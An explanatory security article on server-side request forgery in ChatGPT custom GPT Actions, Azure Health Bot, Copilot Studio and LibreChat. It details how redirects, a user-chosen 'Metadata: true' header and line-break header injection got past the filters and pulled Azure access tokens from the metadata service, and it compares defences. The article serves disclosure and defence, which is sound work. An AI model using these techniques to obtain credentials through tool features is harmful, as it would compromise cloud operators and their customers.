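# Server-side request forgery through ChatGPT custom GPT Actions

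## How Actions send requests, and why cloud metadata services attract attackers

In November 2025, the security engineer Jacob Krut disclosed a flaw in Actions, the part of a custom GPT that calls outside web services. A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that a user configures with instructions, files and tools. Krut built one and used it to make OpenAI's servers fetch an access token from an internal service of Azure, the Microsoft cloud platform they were running on. OpenAI had already patched the flaw when SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Vulnerability Exposed Underlying Cloud Infrastructure* reported the details.

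Security engineers call this kind of flaw server-side request forgery, or SSRF. The attacker makes a server send a request that the attacker could not send directly, to a destination the attacker chooses. SSRF is older than chatbots and does not require AI. Actions create an opening for it because they send requests to addresses that strangers supply. On Azure, such a request can reach information that is available only from inside the machine.

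### Server-side request forgery and the confused deputy

Link previews are an everyday example. When someone pastes a link into a chat application, the application's server often fetches the page and displays a title and picture from it under the message. Suppose an outsider pastes a link to a staff-only page on the company's internal network. A firewall blocks the outsider from opening the page, but the chat server is behind the firewall and can reach it. If the server doesn't check where a link leads, it fetches the page and shows the outsider part of it in the preview.

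That is full-read SSRF, in which the attacker sees the target's response. If the application shows only a generic "no preview available", the attacker has blind SSRF, in which the request still goes out but the attacker never sees the response. Blind SSRF is less useful, but attackers can still map an internal network from whether connections succeed and how long they take to fail, according to OWASP's *A10:2021* (2021), an entry in a widely used list of web application risks.

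The chat server in this example is a "confused deputy", a trusted program that uses its own privileges on someone else's behalf. The term comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code for the machine, and name a file to receive its debugging output. Staff had given the compiler permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics, but that directory also held the billing records. One customer named the billing file as the debugging output file. The operating system checked whether the compiler had permission to write there, which it did, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

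Hardy concluded that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the customer who started it and the permission on its directory, and that nothing in the system tied a particular write to one or the other. Hardy also noticed that the code for the debugging output was correct when the programmers wrote it, and became wrong when the staff later gave the compiler an extra permission for an unrelated purpose. Similarly, code that fetches web addresses can do little harm on a machine with no special access, but it becomes dangerous when someone moves it inside a private network or onto a cloud machine that has its own identity.

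Hardy considered having the compiler refuse to write to the billing file, but rejected the idea because the directory held other sensitive files. OWASP gives similar advice about SSRF, warning developers against lists of forbidden addresses, which attackers have tools to bypass, and recommending a list of permitted destinations instead. Such a list works well for a program that contacts only three known servers, but much less well for a product whose selling point is that anyone can connect it to any public web service.

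OWASP gave SSRF its own entry, the tenth and last, in the 2021 edition of its Top 10, mainly because practitioners ranked it first in a survey. Test data showed an average incidence of only 2.72%. OWASP explained that fetching a web address had become a common feature and that cloud services were making the consequences of SSRF worse. SecurityWeek's *Two New Web Application Risk Categories Added to OWASP Top 10* (2025) reported that the 2025 edition folded SSRF into "Broken Access Control", the top category.

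Part of the reason is probably that the list has only ten places. NVISO's *OWASP Top 10 2025*, a review by a security consultancy, notes that the categories have grown broader with each recent edition to make room for new ones. OWASP had also said in 2021 that it hoped to merge SSRF into a larger category. But SSRF also fits under access control, which decides who may reach what. In the link-preview case, an access rule allowed only machines on the internal network to open the staff page. The rule failed because it checked which machine was connecting but not whom the machine was connecting for. Semgrep's *OWASP Top 10 2025* calls SSRF "fundamentally an access control problem" for this reason, and MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A01:2025* lists both SSRF and the confused deputy among the category's weaknesses.

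### A weather Action from start to finish

OpenAI's *Weather.gov example*, a tutorial for builders, connects a custom GPT to the public forecast service of the US National Weather Service. It shows the ordinary path of a request and who controls each part.

The builder starts with an OpenAPI schema, a structured file that specifies which server an Action calls, which operations exist and what inputs they take. The weather schema names one server and two operations. The first takes a latitude and longitude and returns the responsible forecast office and a pair of grid coordinates. The second takes that office and those coordinates and returns the forecast. The model relies on short, plain-English descriptions in the schema to decide which operation fits a question and what to put in each field.

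Next, the builder leaves the authentication settings empty because the weather service is open to everyone. A commercial service would usually require an API key, a secret string that identifies the customer, or a sign-in by the user. Finally, the builder instructs the model to find the coordinates of the place the user mentions, run the first operation, feed its results into the second, and answer from the forecast.

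A user then asks what to pack for a weekend in Washington. OpenAI's *GPT Actions* explains that the model picks the relevant operation and writes the inputs in the format the schema prescribes, here a latitude of 38.9072 and a longitude of -77.0369. OpenAI's software, not the model, builds the web request from these inputs and sends it to the weather service. The response goes back to the model, which runs the second operation in the same way and turns the forecast into a packing list.

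The builder can trigger a request without waiting for a user's question. The editor shows a Test button next to each operation, and OpenAI tells builders to press it and inspect the detailed input and output of every call. This helps with debugging, but it also means that SSRF through an Action would be full-read from the start for someone probing OpenAI's network, because the feature is meant to show the response. To prevent SSRF, OWASP advises against sending raw responses back to the client, which an Action could hardly avoid while still being useful.

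The request also leaves from OpenAI's side. OpenAI's *Production notes on GPT Actions* tells owners of outside services to expect calls from a published set of network addresses and suggests that they allow those addresses through their firewalls. So the builder chooses the destination, the model fills in the details, and an OpenAI machine makes the connection with whatever network access it has. The arrangement is the same as with Hardy's compiler, except that the input is a web address instead of a file name.

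### What the documentation allows

The production notes require all Action traffic to use HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, on port 443, and the receiving server must present a valid public certificate. A call may take no longer than 45 seconds. Requests and responses may contain only text, and each must stay under 100,000 characters. The size limits would not stop an attacker from retrieving an access token, which is a short piece of text, but the HTTPS rule would block requests to any target that accepts only unencrypted connections.

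Actions also restrict request headers, the named values sent with a web request separately from its address. According to the production notes, "Custom headers are not supported", so a builder can't use the schema to attach arbitrary headers to a call.

The authentication settings give builders more freedom. OpenAI's *Configuring actions in GPTs* says that a builder who selects API key authentication can have ChatGPT send the key in one of two standard forms or in a custom header. Builders need the custom header because many services require the key under a header name of their own. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT Actions Custom API Key header returns 400*, a user tried to connect a custom GPT to the business software Kintone, which requires its token in a header called X-Cybozu-API-Token. The user typed that name into a field labelled "Custom Header Name" and put the token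 in the field for the key, but the call failed with an error. In effect, the builder chooses both the name and the value of one header.

Unless the builder specifies otherwise, ChatGPT asks the user for confirmation every time an operation might change something, and offers an "always allow" button for operations that use GET, the web's standard method for reading data. This protects users from other people's Actions, but it doesn't protect OpenAI from builders testing their own custom GPTs, because they are also the users who give approval.

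Administrators at Enterprise and Edu customers can also restrict Actions to approved domains, but individual accounts have no administrator to do this. OpenAI now plans to retire custom GPTs, but the same documentation still applies to existing ones.

### The Azure metadata service

A program on a rented cloud machine often needs information about the machine, such as its name, region or network settings. Cloud providers provide this through an internal web service called a metadata service. Azure's Instance Metadata Service (IMDS) is at the address 169.254.169.254. Microsoft's *Azure Instance Metadata Service* describes this address as non-routable, meaning that only software on the virtual machine can reach it and the traffic never leaves the physical computer that hosts the machine.

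Because of that isolation, Microsoft left out most of the usual protections for a web service. IMDS uses unencrypted HTTP and requires no password. Every process on the machine can use it unless the owner adds a local firewall rule to limit access to certain processes. Microsoft warns that IMDS "is not a channel for sensitive data" and that owners should treat whatever it returns as shared among all the applications on the machine.

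The same service also issues access tokens, which is hard to reconcile with that warning. Before such services existed, a program that needed to read from a database or a storage account had to keep a password somewhere, where it could leak. A managed identity is an account that Azure attaches to a machine so that its software can use other Azure resources without a stored password. Microsoft's *How managed identities for Azure resources work with Azure virtual machines* describes the steps. Azure creates the identity and gives its certificate to the metadata service. The owner assigns the identity one or more roles, which determine what it may do. When a program on the machine needs access to a resource, it requests a token from the metadata service, which obtains one from Microsoft's sign-in system and passes it on. The program then presents the token to the resource.

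These are bearer tokens, so whoever holds one can act with the permissions of the identity behind it. The sample response in Microsoft's *How to use managed identities for Azure resources on an Azure VM* shows a token that lasts 3,599 seconds, or about an hour. The program requesting the token specifies which resource it is for. One option is Azure's management interface, which customers use to create, change and delete their cloud resources. According to Microsoft, any code running on the machine can request a token for any identity attached to it. The machine is the security boundary, and SSRF gets an attacker's request across it without breaking into the machine, which is why metadata services are such a common target.

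The damage depends on what the roles permit. The best-known case is the 2019 breach of Capital One, a bank that ran its systems on Amazon's cloud, AWS. Krebs on Security's *What We Can Learn from the Capital One Hack* (2019), citing an unnamed source with direct knowledge of the investigation, reported that the intruder got a misconfigured web firewall to relay requests to Amazon's metadata service, which provides credentials. Wiz's *Capital One incident March 2019*, an entry in a security company's incident database, adds that the firewall had far more permissions than it needed, and that the intruder used those permissions to copy more than 100 million credit applications from private storage.

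Azure has two rules meant to make this kind of relay harder. IMDS rejects any request that lacks the header `Metadata: true` and any request that includes an `X-Forwarded-For` header. Microsoft gives both rules the same purpose, which is to ensure that requests are meant for IMDS and haven't been redirected there, but they catch different things.

The Metadata header is meant to stop attacks like the link preview case, where the attacker controls the address that the server fetches and usually nothing else. The server's standard headers don't include the Metadata header, so the request fails. Microsoft describes the header as a mitigation against SSRF. Its name and value are publicly documented and the same on every Azure machine, so it only protects against attackers who can't add headers to the request.

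Proxies, which are servers that pass on other people's requests, commonly add an X-Forwarded-For header to record where a request originally came from. Microsoft doesn't explain why IMDS rejects requests with this header, but it does say that IMDS is not intended for use behind a proxy. The rule would plausibly block an outsider's request that a firewall or gateway forwards with the header added. It doesn't block a request that a server composes itself, as OpenAI's servers do for an Action, because that request has no earlier sender to record.

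Going by the documentation alone, an Action should not be able to get a token from IMDS. Actions must use HTTPS, and IMDS offers only plain HTTP. IMDS also requires a particular header, and the schema cannot add headers. The weak point is the API key setting, which lets the builder choose a header's name and value.

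## 2024: the same weakness in two Microsoft chatbot products

More than a year before Krut's disclosure, researchers at the security company Tenable obtained Azure access tokens through two Microsoft chatbot products, Azure Health Bot and Copilot Studio. Like Actions, both products let customers connect a chatbot to outside web services. Both had filters to block requests to the metadata service, but the researchers got past them with a redirect, a server's reply that tells the client to fetch a different address.

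When a site moves a page, its server answers requests for the old address with status code 301 or 302 and the new address. Browsers and many other programs then request the new address automatically. An attacker can use this to get past a filter that checks only the first address. The attacker gives the chatbot service the address of a public server, which passes the check, but has set up that server to redirect every request to 169.254.169.254. The chatbot service follows the redirect from inside Azure, where it can reach the metadata service at that address. A redirect can also change the protocol, so a request that starts over HTTPS can reach a service that accepts only plain HTTP, unless the client refuses to switch.

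Tenable had already used this method that spring. Its *SSRF Security Feature Bypass in Azure AI and ML Studios* (2024) describes a flaw in two Microsoft tools for building AI applications. The tools refused to contact internal addresses but followed redirects to them. The researchers reached a monitoring page that could reveal other internal machines and services, though they did not report getting a token. They told Microsoft about the flaw on April 30, and Microsoft said on June 4 that it had fixed it.

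### Azure Health Bot

Healthcare organisations use Azure Health Bot to build virtual assistants for patients and staff. An insurer's bot might look up the status of a claim, and a hospital's might help a patient find a nearby doctor, according to The Hacker News' *AI-Powered Azure Health Bot Service* (2024). The bots get this information from other systems through data connections, in which the organisation enters the address of an outside service and Microsoft's servers send requests to it. In a general-purpose connection, the organisation can also add headers to these requests, according to Microsoft's documentation.

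In *Compromising Microsoft's AI Healthcare Chatbot Service* (2024), Tenable describes testing whether this feature could reach Microsoft's internal systems. Direct requests to the metadata service failed. The researchers then pointed a data connection at their own server, which redirected the request to the metadata service, and they received a valid description of the machine. The metadata service rejects requests without a Metadata header, so Health Bot had almost certainly resent the researchers' headers when it followed the redirect.

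Next, they obtained a token for Azure's management interface and used it to list the subscriptions they could access. A subscription is an account under which Azure groups and bills resources. This gave them the identifier of a subscription internal to Microsoft. When they listed its resources, they found "hundreds and hundreds of resources belonging to other customers". They stopped there and reported the flaw on June 17, 2024.

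The researchers stopped, so it is unclear how much an attacker could have done. Tenable thought an attacker could probably have moved on to other resources, and its *Microsoft Azure Health Bot Server-Side Request Forgery (Data Connection Endpoints)* (2024) says the tokens allowed someone to manage other customers' resources. Microsoft seems to have disagreed. Its *Azure Health Bot Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2024) gives the flaw, CVE-2024-38109, a score of 9.1 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale. The score is based on a high impact on confidentiality and availability but none on integrity, so an attacker could read data or disrupt the service but not alter anything, whereas someone who can manage a resource can usually alter it too. The roles behind the token would settle the question, but neither company published them.

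Tenable didn't report seeing any patient records. Jimi Sebree, the researcher credited with the finding, said in Dark Reading's *Microsoft Azure AI Health Bot Infected With Critical Vulnerabilities* that each customer's risk depended on what information it had made available to the service. Sebree also called the attack "trivial" and said it required only general experience using the product.

### The fix and the endpoint it missed

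Microsoft confirmed the report on June 22 and by July 2 had deployed a fix in all regions that made data connections reject all redirects. Microsoft could instead have checked the address again at each redirect. This would have kept legitimate redirects working but relied on the filter to recognise every forbidden destination. Rejecting all redirects is simpler and probably inconveniences few customers, since they can enter the new address if an outside service moves.

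Tenable had asked on June 24 to continue its research, and Microsoft had asked it to wait. After the fix, the researchers confirmed that their original attack no longer worked, but they found another endpoint (an address where a service accepts a particular kind of request) that still followed redirects. This endpoint checked whether a separate type of data connection was valid. These connections were for FHIR, a standard format for exchanging electronic medical records. Microsoft says customers need to provide only a base address for them.

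This second flaw was less serious because the researchers couldn't control the request's headers. They could redirect the request to the metadata service, but without the Metadata header they had no direct way to get a token.

The FHIR endpoint flaw still let requests reach other internal systems. Tenable's *Microsoft Azure Health Bot Server-Side Request Forgery (FHIR Endpoint Validation)* (2024) lists WireServer, which Azure uses to communicate with its virtual machines, and parts of the infrastructure that ran the product's software. Microsoft said the flaw gave no access across customers. Tenable reported it on July 9 and saw a fix in its own copy of the service by July 12. Microsoft had rated the first flaw Critical. It rated this one Moderate, then raised the rating to Important after Tenable objected.

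### Copilot Studio

Tenable reported the Copilot Studio flaw on June 21, four days after its first Health Bot report. Copilot Studio lets customers build chatbots that use their organisation's data. A builder can define phrases that trigger actions, and one available action sends a web request to an address the builder chooses, with headers the builder can set.

Tenable's *SSRFing the Web with the Help of Copilot Studio* describes how the researchers tested the filter on this action. The filter blocked the metadata service's address, the same address written as a single decimal number, and a domain name that resolved to it. Microsoft had evidently anticipated some common tricks, because a filter that only searched for the address in its usual form would have missed the last two. The filter did not stop a redirect from the researchers' own server.

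The redirected request produced a different error from the blocked ones, which Tenable took as progress. The request was now reaching the metadata service, which rejected it because of its headers. The researchers could add the required Metadata header in the editor, but removing the forbidden X-Forwarded-For header was harder because Copilot Studio added it automatically.

The researchers got around the X-Forwarded-For rule because the editor accepted line breaks inside a header's value. In a web request, each header occupies its own line, and a blank line separates the headers from the body, which holds the request's content. By adding line breaks to one of their own headers, the researchers could end the header section early, so the X-Forwarded-For line became part of the body and the metadata service ignored it. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio SSRF* adds that they could also use a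 line break to corrupt the X-Forwarded-For header's name so that the service no longer recognised it. Neither of the metadata service's header rules offered any protection once an outsider could control the headers' text.

The machine's metadata then appeared in a chat message, so this was full-read SSRF. The researchers also obtained a token for the management interface and learned from it that the machine's identity had access to two subscriptions. One of them contained an internal database on Cosmos DB, Microsoft's cloud database service. With the token, they could get the database's master keys, which let the holder read and change its contents.

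The database also restricted connections to Microsoft's own infrastructure, but Copilot Studio was part of that infrastructure. The researchers used the keys to create the credentials the database required, put them in the headers of another Copilot Studio request, and received a valid response. Like the metadata service's isolation, the network address restriction failed because it treated a request from a Microsoft machine as one that Microsoft intended to make.

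Tenable concluded that an attacker could read and write to the database, although it described this access as "apparent" in its advisory. Its researchers tested from several customer accounts and found no readily accessible data belonging to other customers. But customers shared the same infrastructure, so damage to it could have affected many of them. Tenable acknowledged that it didn't know how serious that damage might be. The researchers could also reach other machines on the same internal network without restriction.

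Microsoft (2024) recorded the flaw as CVE-2024-38206, rated it Critical with a CVSS score of 8.5, and said nobody had exploited it. Tenable lists versions before July 31 as affected. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Vulnerability Led to Information Disclosure* reported that Microsoft published its advisory on August 6. Tenable complained that Microsoft had done so without coordinating with Tenable, and released its own advisory on August 20, a week after publishing its Health Bot findings.

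### Why some forged requests got tokens and others did not

In late 2022, the security company Orca Security reported SSRF flaws in four other Azure services. Microsoft (2023) rated them low risk because an attacker could not use them to reach metadata or internal services. Orca thought the flaws could still do considerable damage, but agreed that Microsoft's protections had kept it from reaching the metadata service. One protection was a required header called X-IDENTITY-HEADER, whose value comes from a setting stored on the machine. An attacker who could add headers would still have to find out that value, whereas the value of the Metadata header is public. In the two 2024 products, some internal systems could be reached without control over headers, but obtaining a token required it.

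Microsoft also knew about the redirect problem before Tenable's June reports. Microsoft's *Mitigating SSRF Vulnerabilities Impacting Azure Machine Learning* (2024) says that engineers had blocked similar attacks on that service on May 9 by strictly checking both customers' inputs and redirects. Yet Health Bot and Copilot Studio still followed redirects in June, and the FHIR endpoint still did in July, a week after Microsoft had fixed the main data connections. Engineers appear to have been fixing each endpoint separately. Microsoft said it was also planning stricter controls on traffic between its internal services. These could limit what a forged request reaches even when one endpoint's filter fails.

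Health Bot had at least one more SSRF flaw after that. Microsoft's *Azure Health Bot Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2025) gives it a score of 8.3 and classifies it as a protection mechanism failure, but does not state the cause, so the flaw may or may not have involved redirects.

Tenable stressed that the Health Bot flaws were in the architecture of the service around the AI model, not the model itself. In both the Health Bot and Copilot Studio attacks, the researchers set up the requests themselves and ordinary software sent them, so they did not have to persuade a model to do anything. A week before the Health Bot disclosure, Tenable's *Securing the AI Attack Surface* had warned security teams against neglecting familiar threats to concentrate on newer ones. Its main example of a newer threat was prompt injection, in which an attacker tries to make a model follow instructions by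 placing them in text it will read. Tenable argued that such attacks always depend on how the model behaves, while more conventional flaws can be just as dangerous and easier to exploit.

Sebree told Dark Reading that the Health Bot flaws showed the risks of rushing AI products to market. Haste may be part of the explanation, but Tenable offered no evidence about how Microsoft had developed the product. The problem was also not limited to AI products. Orca Security had found its four flaws "with only minimal effort", and some were in general-purpose services for running code and managing web interfaces.

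## November 2025: the discovery, the disclosure and OpenAI's fix

Krut published a write-up of the ChatGPT flaw on November 10, 2025. Fifteen months earlier, Tenable had described how a redirect and an added header got Azure tokens out of Health Bot, and much the same combination worked on OpenAI's servers.

Krut works at the security company Open Security and also looks for flaws in other companies' products for rewards. SecurityWeek reported that Krut found this one while building a custom GPT. *ChatGPT Exploited Through SSRF Flaw in Custom GPT Actions* (Underhill, 2025) reports that Krut noticed the editor accepted any web address, let the builder configure an authentication header, and had a Test button that sent the request from OpenAI's infrastructure. Together, these features would give someone who looks for SSRF an obvious reason to test for it.

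### From a refused address to a valid token

Krut first tried the metadata service's own address as the server for an Action to call. OpenAI's software refused it because it was not an HTTPS address. An HTTPS rule is meant to stop eavesdroppers from reading traffic on its way to an outside service, and it stopped Krut only because Microsoft had left encryption out of the metadata service.

Krut then gave the Action an outside HTTPS address that answered with a 302 redirect to the metadata service. OpenAI's software accepted the address, and its server followed the redirect over plain HTTP. The redirected request broke OpenAI's rule for Action traffic, which the software had applied to the address Krut entered but not to the redirect address. If OpenAI also kept a list of forbidden internal addresses, its software didn't apply it to the redirect either.

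The request had now reached the metadata service, which rejected it because it had no Metadata header. Microsoft lists the error for a token request without this header as "Required metadata header not specified", so anyone who can read the reply learns what to add, and Actions show replies to the builder. In a blind SSRF, where replies are hidden, an attacker would have found it harder to tell this rejection from a failed redirect.

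OpenAI didn't allow custom headers in the schema, but the API-key setting allowed one under any name. Krut selected API-key authentication, named the header "Metadata" and entered "true", a publicly documented value, in place of a secret key. The software accepted both and evidently had no rule against that header name.

With both pieces in place, the metadata service responded to OpenAI's server, and the Action passed the response back to Krut, including a valid access token for Azure's management interface. The service also bans the X-Forwarded-For header, which Tenable had to work around in Copilot Studio, but that rule doesn't seem to have caused any trouble here. The request type wasn't a problem either, because the service supports only GET, which Actions routinely use to read data.

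### Why the checks failed together

Both of OpenAI's checks examined what the builder typed, not the request that the server finally sent. The HTTPS check approved one address, but the server then went on to another. The ban on custom headers covered the schema, but the server took a header from a different field. A check on the final request would have found an unencrypted connection to 169.254.169.254 with the header `Metadata: true`, which no weather forecast or business application needs.

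The metadata service checked the final request for one required header, but it could not verify who had composed the request. On OpenAI's machines, outsiders could set one header of their choice.

Each feature was fairly harmless on its own. A redirect without the header produced an error message, and without a redirect the header went to a server the builder had already chosen. An engineer reviewing the redirect code and the authentication settings separately could have found both reasonable.

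The attack also depended on OpenAI's server resending the API-key header when it followed the redirect, although the key was meant for the first site. Many HTTP programs drop the standard Authorization header when a redirect leads to a different site, so that the second site can't collect the credential, but they keep headers with other names. If a builder had entered a real key under a custom name, the same behaviour could have sent it to a site the builder hadn't chosen.

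Krut configured and tested the Action personally, so there was no need for prompt injection through hidden text or for another user to trick. If the model took part at all, it called the operation that the builder had defined, as it normally would. Training the model to ignore malicious instructions would therefore have made no difference. An attacker would have needed little more than a web server that could send a redirect and a paid account, since Underhill describes custom GPTs as a premium feature.

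### What the token was worth

Krut confirmed that the token was valid and reported the flaw at once. The write-up says the access was less severe than in other cases Krut had worked on. Tenable's researchers had used their Microsoft tokens to find out what they could reach, whereas there is no published description of what the OpenAI token could reach.

News reports described the flaw's impact differently. SecurityWeek wrote in its headline that the flaw "exposed" ChatGPT's underlying cloud infrastructure, but in its first sentence only that it "may have exposed" some of it. Underhill went further, calling the tokens "privileged" and stating that the one Krut obtained gave access to sensitive cloud resources. The same article mentions that Krut had found worse flaws elsewhere.

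A token allows only what the identity's roles permit, so even a valid token may give none of this access. With a read-only role, an attacker could have listed machines, networks and storage accounts, which would help in planning another attack. A broader role would have let the attacker change or delete them.

Microsoft's *Managed identity best practice recommendations* advises owners to give each identity only the access it needs. Its example of a mistake is making an identity a "contributor", a role with wide powers to change things, on a whole subscription when it doesn't need that access. A server that fetches web pages for Actions has no obvious need to manage Azure resources, so a careful owner would have given its identity very little access. That fits Krut's remark about severity but doesn't prove that the identity's access was limited, since the web firewall in the Capital One breach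 also had permissions it didn't need.

Two features of managed identities could have made the damage larger than the machine's own job would suggest. Owners can attach a single identity to many machines, and Microsoft notes that all of them can then use every role granted to it. A token from an unimportant server may therefore carry permissions meant for another. An attacker with Krut's access to the metadata service could also have requested tokens for resources other than the management interface, such as Key Vault, Azure's store for passwords and encryption keys.

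A token's lifetime of about an hour offered limited protection, because an attacker could keep requesting tokens while the flaw was open. The lifetime mattered more after the patch, since a token stolen earlier could have kept working until it expired. Microsoft says that Azure's systems cache tokens for managed identities for around 24 hours, and that owners can't force a refresh before a token expires.

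"Exposed" is fair in the narrower sense that the flaw revealed facts about OpenAI's infrastructure and a working credential for it. Besides tokens, Microsoft's metadata service can return a machine's operating system image, private network address and subscription identifier, along with any labels and free-form data the owner has attached. Most of this is of little use without further access. Whether the flaw exposed the infrastructure itself depends on the credential's roles, which neither Krut nor OpenAI has made public.

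Christopher Jess, a research and development manager at the application security firm Black Duck, told SecurityWeek that the case showed how small validation gaps "can cascade into cloud-level exposure". That accurately describes the mechanism. Jess called the wider damage "potential", but some of the coverage left that word out.

### The severity rating and the reward

Krut reported the flaw through Bugcrowd, which manages reports and payments for OpenAI's bug bounty programme. OpenAI rated it high severity and, in Krut's words, patched it "almost immediately".

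OpenAI's rating is hard to compare with those from 2024. Microsoft called both the first Health Bot flaw and the Copilot Studio flaw Critical, although the Copilot Studio flaw's score falls in the High range on the CVSS scale. OpenAI published neither a score nor its reasoning. It may have based the rating on what the token could actually do, or on what a stolen cloud credential could do in principle.

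Nobody has reported whether OpenAI paid Krut, or how much. SecurityWeek reported that the programme's average payout over the previous three months was less than $800, and that the highest publicly listed reward since May 2025 was $5,000. If OpenAI paid Krut in that period, the payment was presumably no more than $5,000, unless OpenAI kept it off the public list.

OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025), dated March 26, announced an increase in the maximum bounty from $20,000 to $100,000. SecurityWeek wrongly dated the increase to May. OpenAI reserved the new maximum for "exceptional and differentiated critical findings", so a flaw that it rated high would not ordinarily have qualified.

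Later figures suggest that rewards stayed modest. DIGIT, a technology news site, reported an average reward of $590.95 over three months and 417 rewarded reports in total. The average is a poor guide to rewards for serious flaws, because most of the reports behind it are probably minor. OpenAI originally set the reward for a low-severity finding at $200. *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts* (Willison, 2026) discusses a flaw that let an attacker create a ChatGPT link that could steal another signed-in user's private data, or act on that user's behalf, when the user opened it. OpenAI paid $5,000 for that finding, which Willison thought "a bit cheap".

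### What OpenAI has not explained

The published accounts include no statement from OpenAI about the flaw. They also omit the dates of Krut's report and the patch, so "almost immediately" could mean hours or days, and OpenAI's response time can't be compared with the roughly two weeks Microsoft took to fix Health Bot.

It is also unclear how long the flaw was open. OpenAI introduced custom GPTs in November 2023, so it could have been open for up to about two years, but a later software change could have created it shortly before Krut found it. None of the accounts reports that anyone else exploited the flaw or says whether OpenAI searched its records for earlier attempts. In March 2025, OpenAI said that an outside firm, SpecterOps, was running simulated attacks on its systems, including its cloud environments, but it hasn't said whether those tests covered Actions.

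The only clue to how the fix works is what remains of the feature. In December 2026, OpenAI's help page still listed a custom header as an option for API keys, so OpenAI did not remove the setting Krut used. It may have stopped following redirects, started checking the address after each redirect, blocked its servers from connecting to the metadata service, or banned "Metadata" as a header name.

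Banning only the header name would have blocked Krut's token request, but OpenAI's servers could still have followed redirects to other internal services, as Health Bot's FHIR endpoint did. OpenAI may well have chosen a stronger fix, but an outsider can't confirm that from the documentation.

The accounts don't include a CVE number either. A CVE number identifies a flaw in a public catalogue, whose records typically list the affected product, a description and often a severity score. Companies have not always requested numbers for flaws in online services, since customers have nothing to install, but Microsoft did so for Health Bot and Copilot Studio. On November 20, ten days after Krut's write-up, OpenAI (2025) published a policy under which it assigns CVE numbers to security flaws that outsiders report in its systems. Krut's finding seems to fit that policy, but OpenAI had already patched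 the flaw by then, and nothing indicates that the company later assigned it a number.

### CVE-2024-27564 is a different flaw

Because the custom GPT Actions flaw has no CVE number, it can be confused with CVE-2024-27564, an SSRF flaw in an open-source program that a developer using the name dirk1983 published under the title "chatgpt". People sometimes wrongly describe CVE-2024-27564 as a flaw in OpenAI's ChatGPT.

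INCIBE's *CVE-2024-27564* (2024), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, traces the flaw to pictureproxy.php, a file that takes a web address as input and can be made to send requests for an attacker. The record dates from March 5, 2024, twenty months before Krut's disclosure, and gives the flaw a medium severity score of 5.8. It also notes that the project's name is misleading and might change.

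The confusion spread a year later, when the security company Veriti reported that attackers were using the flaw. Headlines on March 18, 2025 varied in how clearly they identified the target. SecurityWeek wrote of a "ChatGPT Tool" and explained that it came from a third party. Paganini's *ChatGPT SSRF bug quickly becomes a favorite attack vector* (2025) did not make clear in its headline that the bug was outside OpenAI's service. The next day, ThaiCERT's *SSRF Vulnerability in Open-Source ChatGPT Developed by Chinese Developer Exploited in Attacks* (2025) described the program as separate from OpenAI's platform.

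ThaiCERT repeated Veriti's count of 10,479 attack attempts from one network address in a single week. A third of the attempts were in the United States, and the main targets were banks and financial technology companies. One automated scanner can make thousands of attempts without finding a vulnerable server. Veriti also found that 35% of the affected organisations were inadequately protected because their security systems were misconfigured, which doesn't necessarily mean that anyone had broken in.

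Attempts have continued at a low level. GCVE's public vulnerability database entry *CVE-2024-27564* lists one logged on September 5, 2026, by a honeypot, a decoy server that records attacks. These attacks threaten organisations that run dirk1983's program on their own servers, and OpenAI's patch for Actions does not protect them.

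## Since November 2025: defences, similar flaws and the end of custom GPTs

OpenAI has not said how it fixed the flaw. To get a token, Krut needed a redirect, a particular header, an open path from the fetching server to the metadata service, and a managed identity on that server. The table shows what different defences would have done, inferred from Krut's account and the metadata service's documented rules.

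| Defence | Step it breaks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse all redirects | The jump from Krut's outside address to the metadata service | Domain names that point straight to an internal address; endpoints the engineers overlook |
| Recheck the address at every redirect | The same jump | Names that resolve differently after the check; internal addresses missing from the filter |
| Check the numerical address at the moment of connection | The connection to 169.254.169.254, however the request got there | Internal services at addresses the check permits |
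| Egress control | The same connection, even if the application's own checks fail | Every destination the rule permits |
| Reserve "Metadata" as a header name | The token request | Internal services that need no special header |
| Give the fetching machine no managed identity, or a weak one | The issuing of the token, or most of its value | Other internal services; whatever a weak identity may still do |

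Refusing redirects would protect OpenAI better than it protects most services, because Actions also require HTTPS and a valid certificate. An attacker can register a domain name that points to 169.254.169.254, but the metadata service doesn't offer HTTPS, and other internal services would have no certificate for the attacker's domain. The drawback is that Actions would break for builders whose own services redirect for good reasons. Microsoft accepted that drawback for Health Bot, then found it had missed an endpoint.

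Rechecking each redirect keeps those services working but leaves a gap between the check and the connection, because software often looks up the domain name separately for each. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to AI tool connections, describes DNS rebinding, a trick in which a domain returns a different address on the second lookup. A check at the moment of connection avoids this because it examines the address the software is about to use.

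Egress control is harder to apply to the metadata service than to most destinations. Traffic to the service never leaves the physical computer, so a firewall at the edge of the network can't filter it, and the rule has to run on the machine or its host. If another program on the machine needs tokens, the rule also has to distinguish between programs.

Removing the identity leaves no token to steal, no matter how flawed the fetching code is. It does not protect other internal systems that a forged request might reach.

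### LibreChat's Actions

LibreChat, an open-source alternative to ChatGPT that organisations can run on their own servers, also has a feature called Actions. As with custom GPTs, users describe an outside service in an OpenAPI schema and can set a custom authentication header. Three SSRF flaws in the feature became public within four months.

INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66201*, published on November 29, 2025, describes a flaw that let a logged-in user write a schema that made the server fetch addresses only it could reach, including cloud metadata services. Version 0.8.1-rc2 fixed that flaw but had another. According to *CVE-2025-69222 Detail*, a US National Vulnerability Database entry dated January 7, 2026, the default configuration did not limit which services an Action could contact. There was no filter to bypass, so an attacker didn't need a redirect.

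Lisa Gnedt and Michael Koppmann of SBA Research, a research centre in Vienna, found the January flaw. The centre's *SBA Security Advisory* gives it a score of 9.1 and says attackers could use it to reach LibreChat's RAG API, an internal component for searching uploaded documents. The advisory lists 0.8.2-rc2 as the fixed version, while NVD lists 0.8.1-rc2, which must be a mistake because the same NVD entry lists that version as vulnerable. SBA Research also told administrators to set a list of permitted domains and specify the protocol and port for each.

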